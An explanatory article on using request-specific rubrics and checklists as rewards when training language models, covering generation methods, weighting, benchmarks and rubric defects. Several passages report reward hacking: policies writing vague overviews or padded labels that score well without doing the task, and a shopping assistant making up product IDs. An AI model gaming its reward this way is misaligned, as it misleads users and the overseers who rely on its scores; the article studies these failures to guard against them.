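# Request-specific rubrics and checklists as rewards in reinforcement learning

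## What a request-specific rubric reward is

A request-specific rubric reward scores a language model's answers during training. One model reads a user's request and writes a short list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Another model checks an answer against each criterion. The reward is the share of criteria met, and training adjusts the language model to increase it. Researchers call the list a rubric, or a checklist when every criterion is a yes/no question. Published work on training first used the method in July 2025. A year later, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) listed Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the production models whose technical reports describe rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation.

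Suppose someone types: "Plan a one-day walking tour of Lisbon for my parents, who are in their late seventies." A model might write this checklist:

1. Does the plan fit into one day?
2. Are the stops close enough together to walk between them?
3. Does the plan include rest breaks?
4. Does the route avoid steep hills and long staircases?

The first two criteria follow from the request's wording, while the other two are inferred. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example, a walking tour for the elderly, to illustrate requirements that a request implies but doesn't state.

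One answer sends the couple up to the castle, down through the lanes of Alfama and up again to Bairro Alto by evening, without a pause. It fits into a day and the distances are short, so it gets two yeses out of four, a score of 0.5. Another answer keeps to the flat streets of the Baixa and the riverfront, with a long lunch and two café stops. It gets four yeses and scores 1.0. Training then makes the model slightly more likely to produce answers like the second.

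*RubricArmor* (2026) defines the reward in just this way, as the fraction of criteria that pass. Other systems attach weights, because a missed staircase matters more than a tour that runs half an hour over. In the version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out, each criterion has a weight w and a verdict c of 1 or 0:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

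If the staircase criterion weighs 3 and the others 1 each, the castle tour falls from 0.5 to 2/6, or 0.33.

### The parts and their names

The requester is the person who wrote the request, and their intent is what they wanted from the response, including what they left unsaid. An annotator is someone, usually paid, who rates responses to requests that other people wrote. The distinction matters because most of the evidence on whether rubrics work comes from annotators.

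The policy is the model being trained. For any request, it assigns a probability to every possible response, and training shifts those probabilities. The reward is the number that determines which way they shift. The rubric generator is the model that writes the rubric. The judge, also called a verifier, grader or autorater, is the model that decides whether a response meets a criterion, and each of its decisions is called a verdict.

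Two training methods recur in this literature, PPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, in which the policy writes several responses to the same request and each response's reward is adjusted by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If four Lisbon tours score 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the adjusted reward is roughly +1.4 for the best tour, −1.4 for the worst and 0 for the middle two. PPO, the older method, needed a second large model to estimate what an average response would earn, and GRPO does not. Under GRPO, a rubric criterion that every response in the group passes, or that every response fails, does not change the differences between their rewards, so it cannot teach the policy which response was better.

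*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a policy on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The method, known as DPO, raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or new responses from the policy during training. Here a rubric only determines which response is chosen, so the loss treats a pair scored 1.0 and 0.5 the same as a pair scored 1.0 and 0.9.

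### What came before

For several years the standard reward came from human comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the process, known as RLHF. Developers start with a model that can follow questions, collect people's preferences between responses, fit a reward model to those preferences, and then optimize the policy against the reward model. They usually assume that an annotator prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the two responses. The reward model gives each response a single score, without reasons. Gunjal and colleagues argue that such models rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, which annotators may have favored unintentionally.

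When a task has an answer key, developers can train a model without preference data, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares the final number in the model's solution to a math problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code against tests, and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. These rewards are much less open to dispute than preferences, but they aren't available for requests without an answer key, such as planning a day in Lisbon.

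A third approach put the standard into words. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote roughly ten principles and had a model choose the better of two responses according to a principle. They trained a preference model on those choices and used it as the reward for reinforcement learning. They described their selection of principles as fairly ad hoc and made for research purposes. The same principles applied to every request and covered only harmlessness, so judgments of helpfulness still came from human comparisons.

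Request-specific rubrics were meant to supply the detail that general principles lack. For a request about staircases, a rubric can include criteria about staircases, which are much easier to check than "be helpful." Shan and Shao describe a constitution as a probability distribution over criteria before the request is known, and a rubric as a draw from that distribution once the request is known. Lambert describes the aim as getting nearly verifiable criteria for requests that have no verifiable answer.

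*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares a general grading prompt with a request-specific checklist on a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Using the general prompt, a judge gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a string of broken fragments in several languages. Using a two-item checklist, covering whether the text was Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete, the same judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the fragments 0. The example was picked to show the difference, and even here a small program written to check the criteria gave the fragments full marks.

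### From grading to training

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to make marking consistent, and language model researchers also first used them for marking. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, January 2024) contains 500 instructions that subject experts broke into 2,250 yes/no questions, with the score being the share answered yes. Annotators agreed with each other more on these questions than when they rated whole responses from 1 to 5. But splitting up a request does not remove the need for judgment. One instruction asked for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and one of the yes/no questions for it was whether the questionnaire was helpful, which Qin and colleagues noted is hard to get people to agree on.

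Having experts write checklists is slow and expensive. TICK, which Cook and colleagues published later in 2024, had a language model write the checklist from the instruction alone, usually with two to eight questions. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, credit TICK with showing that model-written checklists bring automatic scores closer to human ones. But in their own tests, using checklists only where repeated judgments disagreed gave a statistically significant improvement in 20 of 48 settings when judges compared two responses, and in none when judges scored single responses.

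HealthBench returned to expert-written rubrics in 2025. Physicians wrote detailed rubrics for 5,000 clinical conversations, providing both a demanding test and a large set of professional criteria that others could train on.

Request-specific lists moved from grading to training in July 2025, when the checklist paper used checklist scores to choose pairs for DPO and Gunjal and colleagues used rubric scores as rewards in GRPO. The idea of rewarding a model for meeting written criteria is older. Shan and Shao point to Rule Based Rewards, a 2024 method that put natural-language safety rules directly into RLHF. The new element was a separate list for each request. Lambert's explanation for the timing is that developers were looking for ways to extend verifiable rewards beyond mathematics and code, and that language-model judges had probably just become good enough.

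### From intent to reward

The requester in Lisbon typed only part of what they had in mind. The reward eventually computed from that request depends on every step in between.

The first loss happens before any model is involved, when the requester leaves out something relevant. A rubric can therefore be faithful to the request and still miss the intent. For example, the requester may not think to mention that the father had knee surgery in spring. A rubric generator can guess what people in their late seventies tend to need, but it cannot recover that fact.

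Next the generator turns the text into criteria, and it can misstate the request by dropping a requirement, adding one that nobody has, or weighting them badly. Lambert reprints a ten-item rubric for a museum curator who wanted five obscure artifacts for an exhibit on ancient mysteries. The items cover the number of artifacts, their different cultures and periods, their historical significance, their mysterious origins, and several points of style, but none requires the artifacts to be obscure. A response listing the Antikythera mechanism and four equally famous objects could pass all ten.

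Zhang and colleagues had model judges pick the better response in 1,147 pairs with a known human preference, using either a rubric the judge had written or one from human annotators. Accuracy was 27 percentage points higher with the human rubrics. The gap may well be smaller on ordinary requests, because the pairs were deliberately hard, and many were chosen because the worse response looked longer or more polished. The annotators also inferred the requirements from the text, as the models did, without asking the original requesters.

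When the judge applies the rubric, it might accept "take breaks as needed" as a rest break or overlook the staircase behind the third stop. *Autorubric* (2026) describes rubric-based rewards as interpretable but, unlike answer-key rewards, not deterministically verifiable. People can see which criterion a response failed and dispute that judgment, but no program can determine who is right.

Adding up the verdicts can mislead even when every verdict is correct. With equal weights, a tour that meets the first three criteria but ends in a long climb scores 0.75, even though the parents cannot follow the plan.

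Finally, training changes the policy to favor whatever raises the reward, and labeling each stop "rest break" may raise it as surely as planning a real break. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. Unlike the earlier errors, it may be absent from the responses people use to check the rubric and appear only once training has begun, so a rubric that sorts ordinary answers well can still be a poor training target.

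*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) altered responses to fit or break a model-written rubric, then scored them on a separate rubric written by experts. Responses altered to fail the generated rubric failed 55 to 70 percent of the expert criteria they had previously passed. Responses altered to pass every generated criterion gained much less. Of three rubric generators, only Anthropic's Opus 5 produced a statistically significant gain, of 11 percent. Editing a response is only a stand-in for training a policy, but the generated rubrics were considerably better at detecting damage than at guiding improvement, which a reward has to do.

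### Whose standard a rubric expresses

So far the rubric has described what the requester wants, but the same format, a weighted list of criteria, can also describe the answer an expert would give or the behavior a developer permits.

Expert rubrics are common where mistakes can do serious harm. For *PRBench* (2025), professionals in law and finance wrote criteria with weights from −10 to 10, and independent experts agreed with 93.9 percent of the judgments about whether criteria were valid. This figure measures agreement within a profession and doesn't show whether the criteria match what a person with a legal problem hoped to read. Gunjal and colleagues approximate the same standard more cheaply by showing the rubric generator a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model. Developers usually set out their standards in longer documents, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's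 Model Spec, which states how OpenAI intends its models to behave.

These standards often agree, and then the distinction doesn't matter. But suppose a tenant asks for a plain yes or no on whether the landlord can keep the deposit. A reply of just "no" may score low on an expert's rubric, since a lawyer would want the jurisdiction, the exceptions and a warning about deadlines. A lawyer's approval doesn't settle whether the tenant would be grateful for those additions. An expert's standard can also conflict with a developer's policy. For example, a physician might name a dose that the policy keeps out of the answer.

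The sharpest conflicts are between what the requester wants and what the developer wants. In one test prompt in *Constitutional AI*, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi. A checklist faithful to that request would include whether the method works, but Bai and colleagues trained their model to refuse. This conflict may partly explain why the checklist-based reward in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* picked the better response only 71.4 percent of the time on a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 93.0 and 90.5 percent for two conventional reward models. The paper warns that the method is no substitute for safety training.

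One rubric often mixes the standards without labeling them. A checklist-writing prompt in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) permits both criteria stated in the instruction and "generally sensible criteria for the problem domain", and leaves the generator to decide what is sensible. Half of the museum curator's rubric comes from the curator's own words, and the other half rewards clarity, engaging language and consistent formatting. Shan and Shao warn that the way a system adds up its criteria can hide whose values dominate. A response that fails one of the curator's own criteria can get the same score as one with untidy formatting.

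## Writing a rubric for each request

The simplest way to get a rubric for the Lisbon request is to give the request to a model and prompt it for criteria. The model then works from the wording of the request and its training on cities and people in their late seventies. Developers can also give it several attempts at the tour to illustrate common mistakes, or a professional guide's tour, or two tours and a note of which one people preferred. Each addition gives the model more material for the rubric, but also brings in someone else's idea of a good tour. None of these methods involves asking the requester what they want.

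### Starting from failed attempts

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares the two ways of writing a checklist that take the least effort, using either the request alone or the request with sample responses. It defines a response as acceptable if and only if the answer to every question on the checklist is yes. For that to hold, a checklist has to be comprehensive, covering most of what matters, and natural, meaning that the request entails each item. To make checking easier, the researchers also wanted items to be objective, so that a judge or a program can settle them, and atomic, covering one aspect each. Easy checking mattered to them because giving undeserved credit often does more harm in reinforcement learning than withholding deserved credit.

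The direct method only prompts a model for a checklist. Its likely weakness is that the questions just repeat the request. The candidate-based method defines a requirement as anything whose absence makes a response fail, so it derives the checklist from possible failures. Models of varying ability first answer the request, and the rubric generator then reads their answers and lists all the ways they could fail. For example, a weak model's Lisbon tour might pack in fourteen stops. A generator that reads only the request might overlook the number of stops, but one that has also read this tour could add a question about whether the couple can get through the plan without rushing.

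The generator also gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. For the request "make a sentence with 'dense'", it gave 100 to containing the word and 75 to being a coherent, grammatical sentence. These weights don't quite fit the strict definition, because a fluent sentence without the word "dense" is unacceptable under that definition but would still earn 75 of the 175 points, or 43 percent.

The researchers used the candidate-based method to build WildChecklists, a set of 130,000 requests with a checklist for each. The requests come from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots, excluding any that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns. Four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters generated the sample responses, and a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the checklists without input from the people who made the requests.

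To compare the two methods, the researchers rated checklists by hand for 50 of InFoBench's easier requests and had GPT-4o rate them for all 500. The last row gives the percentage of requests for which the rater preferred each method's checklist.

| | Candidate-based (by hand) | Direct (by hand) | Candidate-based (GPT-4o) | Direct (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 82.0 | 74.0 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
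| Atomic | 90.0 | 68.0 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| Objective | 91.9 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Natural | 93.9 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
| Preferred overall | 56.0 | 38.0 | 51.2 | 40.6 |

In the hand ratings, candidate-based checklists were far more atomic, clearly more comprehensive and very slightly less natural. The checklist paper describes the trends in the two sets of ratings as consistent, but GPT-4o rated candidate-based checklists as less comprehensive, and comprehensiveness probably matters most for whether a high score means the requester got what they wanted. GPT-4o may be the worse rater, since it rated almost every checklist as atomic. But it could also be right, because a generator that is listing failures may leave out requirements that every sample response met. The hand ratings are also limited evidence, since their overall preference was 28 requests to 19, a split that chance could easily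 produce, although GPT-4o had the same overall preference on the larger set.

Candidate-based checklists produced modestly better results in training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each kind of checklist and tested it on FollowBench, where the hard satisfaction rate is the share of responses that meet every constraint in the request. The rate was 71.4 before training, 72.8 with direct checklists and 75.3 with candidate-based ones. On InFoBench the two kinds were about level, at 84.3 and 84.1, and both were about six points above the starting model, so the gain there seems to come from using a checklist of either kind. On IFEval, a test of format instructions that a program can check, the model scored 78.6 with candidate-based checklists and 76.9 with direct ones, but the researchers attributed slight differences on that test to noise.

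### One criterion for every request

In early experiments with checklist rewards, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. Such an overview could still earn a high reward. For example, "This one-day tour links nearby stops along flat streets, with regular breaks" touches on all four Lisbon criteria without naming any streets. A sensible reader would object that this isn't a plan anyone could follow, but the judge only checks the criteria on the list, and none of them requires a usable plan.

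To fix this, the researchers added the same item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. This universal criterion requires the response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and to suit the context, whether professional, friendly, formal or neutral. Suppose the four Lisbon criteria also weigh 100 each. An overview that passes all four but fails the universal criterion then scores 80 instead of 100. This is still higher than the 60 given to a real tour that leaves out the rest breaks and includes a staircase.

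The universal criterion breaks the researchers' own rule of atomicity, because a response can fail it for padding or for the wrong tone, and the verdict doesn't show which. It also treats extra information as unwelcome to every requester, which is reasonable for most but wrong for some.

Other systems reserve a fixed share of the reward for such general criteria. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) give 30 percent to safety, factuality and formatting and 70 percent to request-specific criteria. When they trained a shopping assistant on request-specific criteria alone, it began to duplicate recommendations and make up product IDs. Adding the general criteria largely fixed both problems.

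### Starting from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues worked in medicine and science, where a rubric generator may lack the information to specify what a correct answer contains. Their first design principle is therefore to base each rubric on expert guidance. They provided this guidance as a reference answer to each question, which GPT-4o used to write the medicine rubrics and o3-mini used to write the science rubrics. Their other principles are that a rubric should cover several dimensions of quality, including common mistakes, that it should rank criteria by importance, and that a judge should be able to check each criterion without outside knowledge.

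Their prompt asks for 7 to 20 items, and the generators stayed near the bottom of that range, with an average of 7.5. Each item carries one of four labels:

- Essential, for a fact or safety check without which the response is invalid
- Important, for reasoning or completeness that strongly affects quality
- Optional, for helpful style or extra depth
- Pitfall, for a mistake or omission that is common on this particular question

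When the researchers computed a weighted sum, they gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The finer distinctions seem not to matter much. On HealthBench, the benchmark with physicians' rubrics, a policy trained on the full rubrics scored 37.2 percent. Leaving out the pitfalls gave the same score, dropping the labels raised it to 38.8, and keeping only the Essential items lowered it to 34.9. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that good pitfalls are hard to write because the generator has to anticipate the policy's mistakes, a difficulty that sample responses are supposed to ease.

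Their comparison of rubric sources used about 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and another 1,000 for testing. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B throughout, and only the reward changed:

| Reward | Reference answer used? | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | No | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | Yes | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric | No | 32.0% |
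| Generated rubric | Yes | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | Not applicable | 34.8% |

Compared with the plain rating, a rubric alone adds about 8 points, and a reference answer alone adds about as much. Together they add 12, so their benefits partly overlap, but a reference answer still improves a rubric by 3.9 points. A generated rubric with a reference does about as well as a human-written rubric.

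The paper claims that "even the weakest RaR variant significantly surpasses Reference-Likert", meaning that the rubric written without a reference answer clearly beats the rubric-free judge that has one. However, its own table puts them only 0.3 points apart, 32.0 against 31.7, with no error bars. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compared two trained policies on 500 HealthBench prompts, with three responses to each, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference extended about 1.1 points on either side. A gap of 0.3 is well inside noise of that size. The table does support the claim that a rubric written from the request alone can match a judge that has the expert's answer, which is a respectable result for a method that needs no expert.

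A better generator makes up part of the difference. Without references, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2 percent, compared with 32.4 for o3-mini and between 31.1 and 32.7 for three sizes of Qwen model. Much stronger generators have appeared since, so a reference answer may well add less now than it did in 2025, at least on questions where it mainly supplies knowledge.

### Whose answer the reference is

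A rubric can take specific requirements from a reference answer, as in one of the medical examples from Gunjal and colleagues. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram patient with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents, warns against correcting too fast, and recommends about 150. The rubric lists recommending about 150 milliequivalents as an Essential criterion, and it also requires the response to show the calculation step by step.

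Suppose another physician could justify a different starting dose. An answer that gave that dose and met every other criterion would score 0.81 under the weighted sum, and training would push the policy away from it and toward 150. A developer wants this if the reference is right, but the criterion records one expert's choice, and the rubric doesn't distinguish facts that every good answer must contain from preferences of the person or model that wrote the reference. The requirement to show the arithmetic is one such preference, since the question was "how much" and someone at a bedside may have wanted just a number and a warning.

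To prevent this, the generation prompt describes the reference as ideal but not necessarily exhaustive and says to "use it only as guidance". One of the prompts in *RubricHub* (2026) similarly calls the reference "authoritative context, not content to be copied". The same prompt then asks for criteria that penalize any failure to match the reference's quality, so the generator has to work out for itself which features make the reference good.

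Some references contain too little to cause this problem. In a chemistry example from Gunjal and colleagues, the reference is one sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. It can account for only one of the seven criteria. The generator wrote the rest from the question and its own knowledge, including an Important criterion about "immulcifiers", presumably the questioner's misspelling of "emulsifiers".

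An expert's answer can also be a poor guide to what experts want. Tkachenko and colleagues found that HealthBench's human-written responses do not score highly on the benchmark's own physician-written rubrics, so they gave the responses to their generator as examples rather than ideal answers. Perhaps the criteria require more than a busy physician would write. The 3.9-point gain from reference answers was measured against physicians' criteria, and where a patient and a physician want different things, a better reference could move the rubric further from what the patient wants.

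### Starting from better and worse responses

A pair of responses, unlike a single reference answer, gives some indication of which features matter, because whatever the two have in common cannot explain why someone preferred one of them. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) bases its method, contrastive rubric generation, on this. The generator takes a request with a chosen response and a rejected one, or sometimes a longer ranked list. It first extracts hard rules, which are the explicit requirements in the request. It then identifies what makes the chosen response better and turns that into principles.

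In their example, the request is to rewrite "I was delighted to hear from you" in the negative form. The chosen response is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". Both satisfy the hard rule that the sentence be put in the negative, so that rule doesn't separate them. The contrast yields two principles, that the response should preserve the original meaning and intent while negating it, and that it should keep the sentence's structure and key components. A generator given only the request could have written these principles too, but the contrast makes the need for them clearer.

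A model then judges the pair again using the rubric, and the rubric is kept only if the model picks the originally chosen response. For lists of more than two responses, the rubric must reproduce at least half of the pairwise preferences. Liu and colleagues kept rubrics for 35,700 requests and used them to train a smaller generator. After training, the generator needs only the request, so the pairs are used just once, to teach it which kinds of differences tend to matter.

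The filter keeps only rubrics that agree with the recorded preferences. If annotators favored long answers, it keeps a rubric that rewards thoroughness and rejects one that rewards brevity, even for a quick question. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may still reflect biases in the underlying models and data. They describe the labels as human preferences, but many are not. An ensemble of reward models ranked the responses to the science and medical requests, and for one set of instructions a program checked which response met the constraints. A rubric built from a pair ranked by reward models reflects those models' preferences, which is odd for a method meant to improve on reward models.

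*QUBRIC* instead pairs a strong teacher model's response with one from the policy that is about to be trained. The generator looks for content that the teacher included and the policy missed, so the criteria target the policy's current weaknesses. This contrast seems to matter a good deal. On the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares responses head to head, rubric training raised the policy's score from 71.0 to 76.5, but only to 71.1 when the generator was given just the teacher's response. On creative writing, leaving out the policy's response lowered the score by 5.0 points. But the method assumes that the requester would prefer the teacher's response. Nobody checked whether a given requester would have missed what the policy left out, and a longer teacher response will always contain something that a shorter one lacks.

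### How specific a criterion should be

OpenRubrics and QUBRIC give their generators nearly opposite instructions about wording. The OpenRubrics prompt requires abstract items and rules out any that mention concrete facts, names, events or topics. This guards against copying the chosen response, which is the problem with the bicarbonate rubric, but it also makes the principles generic. For a request to describe a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs, the trained generator wrote principles about sensory-rich language, original expressions, consistent tone and avoiding unnecessary elaboration, which would suit almost any piece of creative writing. Under the same rule, the Lisbon criterion about steep hills would probably have to become something like "takes account of the audience's physical needs", and the judge would have to supply the fact that Lisbon is hilly.

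*QUBRIC* recommends criteria that contain the knowledge a judge needs. A judge applying "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" only has to look for that explanation, whereas "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands" requires the judge to know the right one. In the paper's tests, different judges agreed somewhat more often on specific criteria, though the comparison included only 59 vaguer ones. So specific criteria reduce the judge's errors, but they do more damage when the generator is wrong, since a judge will enforce a mistaken dose. Specific wording seems safer for a question with one right answer, but for the Lisbon tour it would be unreasonable to demand lunch at a particular café.

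*QUBRIC* rewrites requests that are too open for specific criteria. One user had asked, in imperfect English, what testosterone level is safe in men. The rewritten version addresses a sports medicine consultant who is reviewing an Olympic powerlifter's unusually high result. Ten of its 13 criteria distinguished between the policy's responses. An earlier kind of rewrite had asked for the limit in a particular medical guideline, but every response failed all six criteria, which left no training signal. The powerlifter version is more useful for training, but a high score on it is no evidence that the policy would tell the original user what level is safe.

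### What more context buys

*Rubricon* tests whether giving the same generator more context improves its rubrics. The generator, from a 2026 method called QSRG, wrote one set of rubrics from requests alone and another with sample responses and, where available, expert reference material. Tkachenko and colleagues used each set to score responses from eight models, then compared the resulting ranking with the ranking under experts' rubrics. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With the extra context, the correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.28 on HealthBench and from 0.23 to 0.35 on PRBench's legal and financial questions. On a set of everyday consumer tasks, where only sample responses were added, it rose from 0.23 to 0.30. It fell on a fourth benchmark, but that one had only 28 tasks.

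Adding sample responses, again the only extra context, barely changed agreement with annotators' preferences. On RubricBench's deliberately difficult pairs, scoring with the rubrics identified the preferred response 52.9 percent of the time without the samples and 52.4 percent with them. QSRG was trained to write rubrics from requests alone, so it may use other context poorly, and a different generator might have improved on both measures. Still, the result fits the HealthBench comparison, and the evidence that context helps comes mostly from tests in which experts set the standard.

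All of these methods normally use one rubric per request. Shan and Shao point out that this gives a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty, as if the request had only one reading. *Rubricon* drafts five rubrics from the request, a strong model's responses and any expert material, but keeps only the draft whose criteria best separate the strong model's responses from a weak model's. The five drafts had an average correlation of 0.359 with experts' rubrics, and the selected drafts 0.364, so selection helped very little before the later repairs. The drafts might differ because one assumes that the Lisbon couple tire easily and another that they hike every weekend. Comparing a strong model's tours with a weak model's cannot show which assumption is right.

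## Where a generated rubric misreads the request

Some faults in a rubric make it describe something the requester didn't ask for. Others can occur even when the rubric reflects the request correctly. "The summary is clear" is a fair thing to want from a summary, but two judges can easily disagree about whether a given summary meets it. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) tried to name both kinds of fault. Three experts wrote open-ended critiques of rubrics, GPT-5.2 grouped the critiques into a first list of defects, and the experts revised the list over four rounds until further rubrics added nothing new. They worked through 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. The current list has nine defects, shown here with examples based on the paper's.

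| Defect | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Evaluative words with nothing to anchor them | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Ungrounded verification | A checkable fact, but no means of checking it | "Totals are correct" for 30 invoices, with no totals supplied |
| Non-atomic | Several requirements in one item | One item for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
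| Missing criteria | No criterion for something the request requires | Only tone and grammar, for a 200-word email with a subject line |
| Rigid | Stricter or narrower than the request | One particular library for reading a CSV file |
| Redundant criteria | The same behavior scored twice or more | "Clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "easy to understand" |
| Hackable | Padding can earn a top score | At least ten pros and ten cons, with no check on relevance |
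| Misaligned | The wrong objective, or a false assumption | Five academic citations in a haiku about winter |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor items outweigh the main one | For a memo on whether to freeze a project, 5 points for the filename and 1 for the recommendation |

Missing, rigid and misaligned criteria are misreadings of the request, and bad weighting often is too. The other five defects can occur even when the rubric's writer fully understood the request.

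All nine defects are identified by comparing the rubric with the request, not with what the requester intended. The Lisbon request doesn't mention the father's knee surgery, so a rubric that ignores the surgery has none of these defects.

### A requirement left out

Qi and colleagues apply the label "missing criteria" when a request implies at least one checkable must-have and no criterion covers it. The request may even state the must-have explicitly. *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a two-night hotel stay to cost no more than $300 altogether, with taxes and any mandatory fees counted in that sum. If a generator models its rubric on an earlier hotel request with a limit of $300 per night, the rubric may check the nightly rate and leave out the fees. A room at $280 a night would then pass, even though two nights would cost nearly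 twice the budget.

A generator is more likely to miss unstated requirements, because they aren't in the request's wording. Zhang and colleagues, who built RubricBench, give the example of a request to explain blockchain to grandparents, which rules out jargon even though it doesn't say so. They conclude that models are good at checking explicit instructions and poor at working out implicit ones. That may well be right, but their figures don't separate stated from implied criteria, so the conclusion rests mostly on examples.

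An omission is also hard to notice afterwards. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks that also covers *RIFT*'s defects, classes a missing criterion as a defect of the whole rubric and a subjective or bundled criterion as a defect of one item. Someone who reviews the rubric item by item could approve every item and miss the gap. The judge's verdicts don't reveal it either, since they can all be correct on the existing criteria.

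People also leave out criteria. Qi and colleagues found missing criteria in 47.4 percent of human-written rubrics and 36.7 percent of generated ones. This doesn't show that models are more thorough, because the two groups came from different kinds of task and the percentages are consistent with samples of only 19 and 30 rubrics. It is still a reason not to assume that a human rubric is complete, which matters below because RubricBench uses human rubrics as its reference.

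### An obligation added

One request in RubricBench asks for generic Java code to convert SQL queries into MongoDB queries, "to handle all the cases". The generated rubric required the JSqlParser library and the Visitor pattern, a way of structuring the program, though the user had asked for neither. Code that worked well without them would lose credit, and training on this rubric would teach the policy to use JSqlParser.

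To see how common such additions are, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 574 human-written and 732 model-written criteria from 1 to 5 for necessity and rigidity. A necessity score of 5 means the user asked for the criterion or every correct answer must meet it, and a 1 means the criterion is irrelevant or invented. A rigidity score of 5 means the criterion leaves no room for variation, for example by requiring an exact phrase or word count.

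| | Human criteria | Model criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Average necessity | 3.83 | 3.68 |
| Lowest necessity score | 10.1% | 17.9% |
| Average rigidity | 3.26 | 3.39 |
| Highest rigidity score | 7.7% | 12.8% |
| High rigidity with low necessity | 8.4% | 13.7% |
| Correlation of rigidity and necessity | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The annotators were somewhat stricter on criteria that mattered more, while the models' strictness was only weakly related to how much a criterion mattered. The averages are close, though, and Haiku gave a tenth of the annotators' criteria the lowest necessity score. Either the annotators also invented some requirements, or Haiku is a noisy rater.

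*RIFT*'s annotators, by contrast, labeled 63.2 percent of human-written rubrics as misaligned or rigid (a single category at the time) and only 20.0 percent of generated ones. The human rubrics came from benchmarks for complex instructions and long research reports, where an expert may have one good answer in mind and write criteria that fit only that answer. The annotators also agreed less on this label than on any other, because they had different thresholds for "too strict." So rubric writers in general often add obligations, and it's unclear whether models are worse than people in this respect.

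### An impossible premise and a missing fact

The SQL request has a bigger problem than the library, because it asks for a program that converts every SQL query, and RubricBench's annotators say no program can realistically do that. Their rubric required the response to admit this, define which queries it supports and excludes, and implement only the supported ones. The generated rubric instead required the response to handle "all the cases".

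One response offered a partial converter and claimed that it handled everything. The other explained that full coverage wasn't feasible and provided working code for a subset. The second response scores higher under the human rubric, but the first scores higher under the generated one because it passes the implementation items, while the second fails on completeness. A checklist written on the assumption that the task is possible gives no credit for explaining why it isn't. The human rubric probably matches the requester's intent here, since few people want a converter that fails on queries it is supposed to support.

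Another request reads, in full, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The human rubric required the response to point out the missing information, ask for it and avoid calculating from guessed values. The generated rubric checked whether the arithmetic was valid under the response's own assumptions. A response that assumed 3 percent and computed a figure passed, while one that asked for the rate failed because it gave no number.

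The guess changes the answer a great deal. With annual compounding, a single deposit of 120,000 grows to about 291,000 in 30 years at 3 percent, and to about 519,000 at 5 percent. The request also leaves unclear whether there is only one deposit. If the person deposits 120,000 every year, the total is 3.6 million before any interest. A correct calculation for one of these readings is of little use to someone who meant another.

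However, the human rubric is less convincing here than for the SQL request. A response could show the result for a few interest rates, label them as illustrations and ask which one applies. Many people would find that more useful than a bare question, but it would fail the human rubric's criterion against calculating from guessed values. Under *RIFT*'s definitions, the generated rubric is misaligned because it contains an assumption the request doesn't support, and the human rubric is arguably rigid.

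### A request that people wanted refused

In one of RubricBench's safety cases, a user wants a story about the headless body of a real pop star, with detailed description of his feet and the stump of his neck. The annotators considered this fetishistic content about a real person, and their rubric required a short, respectful refusal that identified the request as inappropriate. The generated rubric required dialogue from the severed head and sensory descriptions of the stump and feet, so it favored the response that contained the story.

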